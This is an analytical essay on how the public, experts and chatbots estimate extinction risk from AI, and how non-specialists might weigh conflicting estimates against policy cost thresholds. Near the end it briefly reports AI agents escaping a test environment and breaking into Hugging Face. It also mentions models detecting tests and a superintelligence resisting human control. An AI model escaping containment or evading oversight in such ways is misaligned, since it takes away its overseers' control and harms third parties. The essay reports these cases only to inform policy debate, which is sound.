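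Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. When Politico offered Americans a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered more options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many of those who choose a pause over continuing may therefore prefer a slowdown. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

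The results in the other five countries were similar. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and in every country it exceeded support for continuing. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, but its own figures show support slightly under half in most of the countries, because many respondents had no opinion.

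### Sincerity and trust

Politico's poll also asked whether people in the industry who warn that AI could kill everyone believe what they say. About half of Americans thought the warnings were genuine, and 26% thought they were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. Americans who voted for Donald Trump suspected marketing more often than those who voted for Kamala Harris. Dima reports that people in all six countries were more inclined to think the warnings were sincere.

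The Express Tribune describes the people giving the warnings in this question as AI leaders, while Dima describes them as researchers and laboratory staff. A chief executive has far more to gain from impressing customers than an employee who resigns does, so a respondent could sensibly give different answers about the two groups.

People can believe that an AI executive sincerely fears his own product and still not trust him to be in charge of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none. Confidence in politicians is also low. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few people thought either party would handle it better than the other.

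The public may also have a different danger in mind than Hubinger does. Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. A headline that puts "73% fear for human survival" next to a safety researcher's estimate of losing control to a superintelligence would suggest more agreement than there is.

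### Why experts are more hopeful than the public

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and found that the experts were much more optimistic about nearly everything. 25% of the experts were highly concerned that AI would cost people their jobs, compared with 56% of the public, and 51% would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025.

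This optimism is compatible with the researchers' estimates of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that AI makes life much better, a 10% chance that it changes little and a 10% chance that it permanently ends human control. Pew would count her among the optimists, and her estimate of disaster would match the median in the latest AI Impacts survey.

Experts also expect AI to become more powerful than the public does. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons. A weak technology cannot cure many diseases or kill many people, so anyone who expects AI to be powerful has reason to raise their estimates of both its benefits and its harms. The panel's results fit this explanation, since its experts also thought that a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 was much more likely than the public did.

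Some of the experts' optimism may come from their own position. People who think a technology will ruin the world are less likely to make it their career, and those who build AI will probably benefit more from it than those it replaces. The experts also misjudged how often ordinary people interact with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans do so almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said they did.

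Chilson uses the same lack of contact to dismiss the public's fears. He notes that in five of Politico's six countries at least a third of people rarely or never use AI, and he expects fear to fade as they use it more. That may well happen with worries about chatbots in offices and schools. Experience is less relevant to fears of extinction, because people wouldn't learn what a superintelligence would do from years of using AI to write emails, and some of the most worried people use these systems all day. Wiblin also suggests that young people, who grew up with digital technology, may be the most anxious.

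When Pew asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, they mostly mentioned losing human abilities such as creativity, thinking for oneself and forming relationships. A notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks such films prepared people to fear AI, whereas nothing had prepared them to fear smartphones. If she's right, some of the public's concern about extinction predates any expert's estimate of it, and polls can't measure how far people have accepted the experts' warnings.

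### What changes people's minds

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

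These were people who had chosen to attend, and their mean estimate of the risk was already about 50%. It rose to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer at all, but how much the others moved depended on what they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
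| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study's abstract gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. Those figures are midpoints of the ranges respondents chose from, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. A news story would report a rise of 20 points if it used the medians, but six if it used the means.

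An hour with an advocate seems to be enough to change newcomers' estimates, even when the advocate faces good questions. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they learned something or merely heard one side's best speaker. It also had no later poll to check whether the effect lasted. The drop among experts comes from two people. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if those who left early were the unimpressed ones, the study overstates the change.

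The result fits with the Forecasting Research Institute's debates, in which well-informed people argued for months and hardly changed their views. Arguments may change minds mainly when people first hear them, which would give whoever explains the subject first a lot of influence.

Warnings from authorities may be less persuasive than their prominence in the news suggests. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that, in an earlier round of research, the firm told people to worry about catastrophic risk because others had warned of it, and that this failed to make a plausible case. The same respondents supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for such rules is therefore weak evidence that people believe p(doom) estimates.

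Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. She points to more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and to cases such as an 86-year-old woman who lost nearly $1 million to scammers using deepfakes of Canada's prime minister. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential threats made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

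That is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. But a short experiment can't test the political version, in which issues compete for limited newspaper space and legislators' limited time. A month of hearings on superintelligence could still displace a bill on deepfake fraud, even if voters cared about fraud as much as before.

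### Asking a chatbot

People can now ask an AI system about the risk directly instead of reading the newspaper. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study by the psychologist Julian Kauk, reports that estimates from 241 language models varied only about a fifth as much as those from human researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

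Chatbots learn from much the same human writing, so three that each answer "about 10%" shouldn't be counted as three independent estimates. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other explanations may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Developers also train models to give measured answers to controversial questions, which could pull them all towards the same moderate figure. Kauk warns that chatbots may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

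The models can't all have copied the AI Impacts median of 10%, because half of them came out before 5 March 2026 and AI Impacts didn't publish that figure until September. They more likely blended many older estimates, such as the 5% median, the 16.2% mean and Hinton's 10–20%.

Two of Kauk's findings don't look like pure repetition of human estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but raised the worst case they allowed for. The better models' estimates may reflect some knowledge of what AI can do, but expensive models may also have absorbed more of what worried experts have written. If growing capability were revealing a danger, one might also expect newer models to give higher estimates than older ones, and they did not.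 Kauk suggests training a model without any published estimates and then asking it for one. Until somebody does that, a chatbot's estimate of 10% should not be treated as evidence beyond the human estimates it came from.

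## How a non-specialist can combine conflicting experts

Someone who reads Hinton and LeCun directly, instead of a headline or a chatbot's answer, still has to decide what to believe when two winners of the same prize contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts* (2001). He asks whether people who will never master a subject can have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

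### Judging experts one at a time

Experts support their views with many claims that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can check them. A novice can't tell, for example, whether a language model can detect when its developers are testing it. But he can notice when one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves several unanswered. That is some evidence that she knows more, even if he can't judge the answers. Quick and fluent replies are much weaker evidence, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them.

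Non-specialists can try this on an exchange from the autumn of 2026. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that such systems will at some point pass human intelligence.

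Alexander's reply works well against the complaint that intelligence isn't a single quantity, since it needs only a rough sense of "more intelligent". Pinker's point about observation needs a separate answer, because even a very intelligent system might need years of slow experiments before it could build a new weapon. A novice can follow both points and still not know whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

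Alexander also claims that Pinker has considered further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. A novice can check this by reading what Pinker wrote. If the claim is true, it counts against Pinker's judgement of how fast AI improves, but not against his judgement of what a superintelligence would do.

Credentials help the novice even less. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The Turing Award certifies that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks. Nobody has a qualification in predicting human extinction, and it's hard to see who could award one. Safety researchers are clearly experts in the weaker sense of knowing the evidence and arguments thoroughly, whether or not they have reached the right answer.

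The test of interests works best when only one expert has a conflict of interest. That seldom happens with AI risk, where money and reputation give some people reasons to overstate the risk and others reasons to understate it. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole research community shares. Researchers who compete for grants may get into the habit of overstating their field's evidence, and a novice who asks a second member of the field for confirmation won't discover it. Safety researchers and company researchers could both have this problem.

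Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice who has seen an astronomer repeatedly get such answers right can infer that she knows something he doesn't. The inference is stronger when a question has countless wrong answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the Moon, because nobody would guess the right one. Proven experts can then train others and vouch for them.

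Nobody has a record like this on extinction. Specialists have done better in scored forecasts of AI progress, but those forecasts have not shown who judges AI's dangers better. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that attempts to build a record from smaller disasters. The project involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems to forecast how likely AI is to cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and if those prove accurate, the forecasts of larger losses will deserve somewhat more trust.

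### When agreement counts

It seems natural to side with whichever view has more experts behind it. Goldman shows that this can be a mistake. Let A mean that one expert believes a hypothesis H, and B that a second expert believes it too. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

[P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not H)].

Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of believing a hypothesis H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One expert's belief then favours H by 4 to 1, and two independent experts who agree favour it by 16 to 1. But suppose the second expert has a 90% chance of repeating the first expert's view, whether H is true or false. The second expert's agreement then multiplies the evidence by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the evidence stays at 4 to 1, even if a thousand such followers agree.

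The second expert's agreement adds evidence if she would have been less likely to agree had her colleague been wrong. This can be true even if she reads his reasons first, as long as she looks for objections he missed and agrees only after failing to find a good one.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that agreement without independence is not always worthless, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Such agreement might count for something if, for example, a young researcher carefully compared Hinton's and LeCun's views before adopting Hinton's. Her choice would give a novice some evidence about Hinton, even if she now repeats everything he says. But a novice rarely knows how people chose whom to follow.

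Many AI risk estimates are far from independent. Hinton gave his 10% in reply to a question that already contained Hubinger's figure. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes AI company staff sorting themselves by whether their estimates are above or below 10%. The description is partly a joke, but a well-known figure can easily become the one that everybody adjusts from. The risk-communication specialist Sandman (2017) argues more broadly that most expert opinion is second-hand, because experts who haven't read the main studies repeat what colleagues say about them.

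The low estimates have the same weakness. Superforecasters have discussed forecasts with each other for years. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan) defends his estimate of "literally zero" partly by saying that most of humanity and all economists agree with him. Even if they do, few of them have looked into the question, so their number adds almost no evidence.

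Experts can also lean the same way without copying anyone's conclusion. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects a selection effect in which arguments get discovered and passed on. If people who fear AI spend more time looking for arguments than people who don't, a newcomer will find more and better-polished arguments for danger, whatever the truth is. Ten newcomers who read them independently would probably reach similar conclusions. Sempere still considers the risk important, but thinks something has gone wrong when people treat disaster as almost certain.

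A standard formula shows how much such a shared influence matters. If the errors of any two among n experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a weak correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the December 2024 survey would be worth about ten independent ones, and surveying a million more would never raise the figure above ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

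Experts can agree on a number for reasons that conflict. The LessWrong post *false majorities* warns against counting two experts together when each would call the other's arguments irrational. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 10%, one because she fears runaway self-improvement and the other because he fears terrorists with AI-designed viruses, and each thinks the other's scenario is fantasy. The combined risk is about 19% if both are right about their own scenario and zero if both are right about the other's, so in neither case do their matching estimates corroborate each other.

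### Which experts are the relevant ones?

A novice also has to know which kinds of expertise are relevant. At least four groups have a claim to expertise on extinction from AI.

People who build AI know it best. They see new models before the public does and are well placed to judge how fast the technology is improving. But Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields the disaster would come from. For example, an expert in training language models may know nothing about how epidemics spread.

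Safety researchers study how AI goes wrong. An accident investigator may know more than an aircraft designer about how planes crash. Safety researchers have also spent years on a question that most of their colleagues have barely considered. However, in Field's small sample, they knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the other respondents.

Forecasters can reply that whether AI will kill everyone is a forecasting question, and that they are the ones who regularly find out whether their forecasts were right. They have practice asking how often confident predictions of upheaval come true. Few have built careers on AI being harmless or deadly. But they have proven their skill only on more ordinary events.

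The economist Tyler Cowen argues for listening to people who know how societies absorb shocks. Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023) quotes him as saying he had not seen a flood of protests about AI from people who study how destructive acts spread through a society and its economy. He believes that "decentralized social systems are fairly robust". A version of the column in Jewish World Review adds that experts from other fields often turn out to be more correct than experts in the supposedly relevant field, though he calls all such judgements provisional.

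Cowen's case is strongest on extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to overcome armies, hospitals, food stores and remote islands, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of how well those would hold out. The lack of protest is weaker evidence, because many of these specialists had probably not studied the question in 2023, and they have no experience of an opponent more intelligent than the people defending against it.

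The four groups know about different parts of the problem, which suggests an alternative to choosing between them. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, the risk is

P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(people lose control, given that they build it) × P(everyone dies, given that they lose control).

AI builders can help most with estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence, safety researchers with whether people would lose control of it, and disaster specialists with whether it could then kill everyone. Forecasters can check whether the three estimates are sensible and consistent with each other. Suppose a builder puts the chance of superintelligence at 50%, a safety researcher puts the chance of losing control of it at 20%, and both assume that losing control would kill everyone. Multiplying their figures gives a 10% risk that everyone dies. If a disaster specialist puts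 the chance that losing control would kill everyone at 5%, the risk falls to 0.5%.

The specialist's 5% must apply to a system clever enough to have escaped human control. If she is thinking of an ordinary cyberattack, her figure will be much too low. The calculation also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which might follow from loss of control even if nobody dies.

### Disagreement among equals

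Philosophers have long disputed what two people should do when they are equally able and have the same evidence but still disagree. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely, since neither has an independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga similarly argues for giving an equal's opinion as much weight as one's own.

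Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference pays too little attention to the evidence. If two friends add up a bill and get different answers, the figures on the bill support the one who added correctly, and she needn't divide her confidence equally between the two answers just because the other made a mistake. A compromise can also leave both people wrong. If two careless forecasters say 20% and 40% when the evidence supports 2%, averaging to 30% still leaves them far too high.

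Kelly's view is hard for a novice to apply to AI, because he can't tell which expert has read the evidence correctly. Christensen and Elga's advice is easier to follow, but it covers only people the novice would have rated equally before hearing their answers. Elga adds that opponents in a tangled dispute often don't regard each other as equals, because they disagree about many related questions. The two clusters of opinion in Field's survey fit this description. An expert who sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off will think a colleague who expects an uncontrollable agent is wrong about several things.

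When one expert puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%, the thousandfold gap suggests that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence badly, but it doesn't show which one. Christensen accepts that if one friend had announced a share of $450, more than the bill for the whole table, the other could dismiss it as a blunder. The diners can see the total on the bill, but there is nothing comparable to check an extinction estimate against, so neither expert can dismiss the other's estimate in the same way.

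Even "the middle" depends on the scale. The midpoint between 10% and 0.01% on the ordinary scale is about 5%, which halves the worried expert's estimate and multiplies the sceptic's by 500. Averaging the logarithms of their odds (log-odds), which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 0.33% and changes both estimates by a factor of about 30.

### Sumner and Hanania

In 2026, the economist Scott Sumner and the commentator Richard Hanania wrote about the position of non-experts. Sumner's article included a 2022 chart in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. About as many experts gave estimates between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. Hanania recommended Sumner's advice and added the results of the December 2024 survey. He wrote that non-experts can generally trust a consensus, but that these data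 show "the field can't agree on anything".

If expert estimates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, their median would be about 3% and their mean would be (1 − 0.001)/ln 1000, or about 14%. An outsider who trusted the experts as a whole would still have to choose between the median and a mean nearly five times as large.

Hanania's conclusion goes a little too far, because most researchers in the 2024 survey agreed that the risk isn't negligible. A quarter said 1% or less, so about three-quarters said at least 1%. Low response rates limit how well this result represents the whole field, but it still shows some agreement. Hanania's post also carries a sponsored message from Mechanize, a company recruiting software engineers to work on AI. A novice who considers experts' interests should consider commentators' interests too, although the sponsorship doesn't change the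 survey figures.

### Averaging three estimates

Suppose Ann puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, Ben at 0.4% and Cara at 0.01%, and all three are answering the same question. The table shows four ways to combine their answers, and what happens to each result if Ann or Cara gives a more extreme number.

| Method | Original answers | Ann says 99% | Cara says one in a billion |
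|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 3.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| Plain average, weights of 10% for Ann, 10% for Ben and 80% for Cara | 1.0% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Average of log-odds, equal weights | 0.35% | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Ann's estimate accounts for 96% of the plain average. A reader who trusts Cara eight times as much as Ann still gets 1.0%, a hundred times Cara's estimate, because Ann's 10% contributes 1% even with a tenth of the total weight. Her contribution falls below 0.1% only if the reader gives her less than 1% of the weight.

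That can be reasonable. Suppose the three are foragers judging whether a mushroom is deadly. If you have no idea which of them knows about mushrooms, there is a one-in-three chance that you should listen to Ann, and her warning alone gives you a risk of more than 3%. Cara's confidence can't cancel it, since Cara may be the one who knows nothing. For the same reason, someone who wants to put the risk from AI far below 1% needs to be very sure that the worried experts are wrong, not just find the sceptics more convincing.

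The reasoning is weaker if Ann had already accounted for Cara's arguments when she chose 10% and simply tends to guess high. Averaging the log-odds suits that case better and lowers the result to 0.35%.

Someone who exaggerates a risk can greatly raise the plain average. Ann can raise it almost tenfold by saying 99% instead of 10%, while Cara can lower it by only about 0.003 percentage points, even if she says zero. Averaging log-odds gives Cara far more power. If she says one in a billion, the result falls to 0.008%, and Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" would reduce it to zero. He may be sincere. Shapira reports that he also gives a 5% chance that all human bodies will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, so his zero depends partly on what he counts as doom.

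The median limits the effect of an exaggerated estimate but not of a copied one. If a fourth person repeats Ann's 10%, the median jumps from 0.4% to 5.2%, the plain average rises to 5.1% and the log-odds average rises to 0.8%. Readers can partly protect themselves by counting people who rely on the same arguments as one source, and by deciding how much to trust each source before seeing its estimate. Someone who then gives an extreme figure should have to offer unusually good reasons to keep that trust.

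### Three ways to respond

A reader could adopt the whole range, from 0.01% to 10%, instead of calculating an average. This reflects the disagreement and doesn't require inventing any weights. But the range is so wide that the reader could support almost any position by quoting one end of it. The range also depends on the most extreme people included. With both Yampolskiy and Prakash Narayanan, it would run from 0% to at least 99%. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the 2024 survey gives a range of 1% to 25%, but that works only if the respondents are the right people to ask and the truth doesn't lie in either of the excluded quarters.

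Deferring to one group gives a non-specialist a usable number. This is sensible when the group has a record of accurate predictions, as astronomers do with eclipses. None of the four groups has such a record for extinction, and choosing Ann's group over Cara's changes the answer a thousandfold. People may also pick the group whose answer they already liked and believe they are deferring to expertise. Relying on any one group also means ignoring what the others know. Someone who had relied only on the superforecasters in 2022 would have been badly surprised by AI's progress in mathematics.

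The case for suspending judgement is that these numbers may not deserve any trust. AI as Normal Technology points out that an estimate is not authoritative just because it is stated as a probability. A reader who finds the evidence behind every estimate too thin can decline to adopt any of them.

People who say they are unconvinced often behave as if the risk were zero. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls this "null hypothesis football", in which each side treats its own position as the default and demands that the other prove its case. Suspending judgement means refusing to accept an estimate of 0.01% as well as one of 10%, but few people who reject p(doom) estimates are equally sceptical of reassurance. Suspending judgement also doesn't help voters and officials, who have to support or oppose AI rules whether or not they have formed an opinion about the risk.

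## What a given probability would justify doing

An official deciding on an AI safety rule only needs to know whether the risk of disaster is above the threshold at which the rule is worth its cost. If the rule is worth its cost at a risk of 2%, she doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%.

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk. The measure reduces the expected loss by rpL, so it is worth taking when rpL is greater than C, or

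p > C / (rL).

C and L must be in the same units, such as years of national income. If a measure costs 0.1 years of income (about five weeks) and removes 10% of the risk of losing 100 years of income, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 × 100), or 1%. People who put the risk at 2% or 10% should support the measure, and people who put it at 0.1% should oppose it. A reader commenting on Hanania's article similarly argued that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy.

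The disagreement about p sometimes matters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold. But if the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.1% and both groups should support it.

The threshold depends on r as much as on the cost. If the measure removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold would rise to 10%. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain whatever people do has a very high p but an r near zero, so they should reject the measure too.

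### Putting a price on the loss

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

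The $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. Removing only a tenth of that risk would be worth $10,000 per person, so r matters here too.

Jones also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country will accept such a loss, but not that accepting it was justified. Covid was also already killing people, so officials had recorded deaths as evidence of the risk.

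### Comparison with nuclear plants and aircraft

If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years means an annual risk of

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the annual risk of death at about that level for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend. Climbers choose their risk, though, and regulators set much stricter limits on risks that other people impose.

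The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, publishes its limits in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the limit that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies to aircraft. The table compares these limits with two estimates of extinction risk from AI: 10% over ten years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly from 2022.

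| Accident | Limit | Regulator | 10% over ten years | 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at a nuclear site kills a given person living nearby | 1 in 10,000 a year | ONR | 105 times the limit | Half the limit |
| Accident at a nuclear site kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | ONR | 1,050 times | 5 times |
| Failure prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | FAA | 1,200 times | 6 times |

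Even the superforecasters' estimate is above the limit for an accident that kills 100 people, and extinction would kill about 80 million times as many.

Most of the British limits are guidance for inspectors, not law. Exceeding one is a strong sign that a plant is breaking its legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR will consider shutting it down. Under that duty, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disportionate to the benefit. For high risks, the regulator starts by expecting operators to accept costs of up to ten times the benefit. In the earlier example, this would lower the threshold from 1% to 0.1%.

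The table has a serious weakness because it compares personal judgements about AI with limits designed for engineering calculations. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of specified accidents by tracing how faults could combine and using records of how often similar equipment has failed. Some parts are still hard to quantify. HSE thought that nobody could justifiably claim that safety software would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times a plant needed it. But nobody has failure records for superintelligences. The table does show that a nuclear regulator who believed the 10% estimate would not tolerate the risk, but it can't show that AI is 1,000 times too dangerous.

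ONR doesn't use numerical limits for sabotage and other deliberate attacks, because an "intelligent adversary" plans its actions. A superintelligence that resisted human control would be more like a saboteur than a faulty pump. ONR still regulates security, by judging the threats, how vulnerable the targets are and how much harm an attack could do.

American officials also regulated reactors before they could calculate the risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that no method for quantifying the safety of the usual type of reactor existed until 1975. Before then, regulators made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection. But they knew which accidents they were trying to prevent, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe often disagree about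 that.

AI companies seldom state how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they mostly use capability thresholds, which require new precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, and urges the company to state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Outsiders could then compare that maximum with the risk estimates given by the company's own staff. However, nobody can yet check whether a model's risk of causing extinction is below 0.01%, whereas testers can check whether it has reached a capability threshold.

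### Measures that backfire or delay benefits

The formula assumes that a measure reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase it, and a rule could increase it by sending the most advanced work to a more careless country. If a measure is as likely to add 10% to the risk as to remove 10%, its average r is zero and it isn't justified at any value of p. If there is a 60% chance that it removes 10% and a 40% chance that it adds 10%, the average r is 2%. The threshold in the example then rises from 1% to 5%, so the people who say 2% and 10% no longer agree on whether the measure is justified.

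Delaying advanced AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose the technology would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year delay would then lead to six million deaths, or about 0.07% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the delay would only have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk, but if it is 0.1%, the delay would have to remove almost three-quarters, which is a lot to expect from one year.

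Higher incomes are a weaker reason to accept the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how much existential risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in return for much faster growth. Extra income matters less as people get richer, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of losing everything. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might not build the technology at all if some risk remained. The finding reverses only if people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they consume more, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

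Their planner has no rivals, however. A real government has to consider what other countries will do if it stops, and that affects r.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

The formula can justify almost anything if L is large enough. AI as Normal Technology points out that some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, including simulated people. If L in the example rises from 100 to 100 billion, the threshold falls to one in 100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

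This kind of reasoning can also support opposite policies. Stopping AI might prevent extinction by a superintelligence, while speeding up its development might prevent extinction by an asteroid or a plague. If L is vast, both policies pass the test, and the choice depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

Advocates of precaution can reply that their case doesn't depend on counting future generations, as Jones's calculation shows. A 1% probability isn't tiny either, since people insure their homes against less likely fires. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to finite losses. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million, which is large enough to favor drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They think it would be unwise to take such measures based on a number that didn't come from a validated method.

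That is a good reason to distrust a policy that passes only with a high estimate of p or an astronomical L, but a much weaker objection to a cheap measure that still passes when p is 0.4% and L includes only people alive today.

### Reasons people can examine

AI as Normal Technology argues that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Good reasons matter even more when the burden falls mostly on some people. For example, if a government bans companies from publishing their models for anyone to download, the businesses and researchers who would have used them can fairly ask why. Telling them that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10% is a poor answer if the experts can't explain how they reached that number. Polls showing public support for a slowdown don't explain it either.

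However, people who bear the risk deserve reasons too. HSE holds that they, not experts alone, should make the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable, with the best technical advice available. Extinction would affect everyone, and hardly anyone has agreed to the risk. British nuclear law puts the burden of proof on the company creating the danger, and many safety advocates would like the same for AI.

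Some restrictions can be justified without a p(doom) estimate. Anyone can examine how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and the incident is reason enough to require stronger test environments. Such a rule would protect other companies even if extinction were impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which do more good than harm even if the extinction risk is negligible. If a measure also brings ordinary benefits worth B, its threshold becomes

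p > (C − B) / (rL).

When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worth taking at any p, provided that it doesn't increase the risk. The figures in this table are invented, with L again set at 100:

| Measure | Cost C | Other benefits B | Share of risk removed r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | None |
| Outside testing of new models | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.5% |
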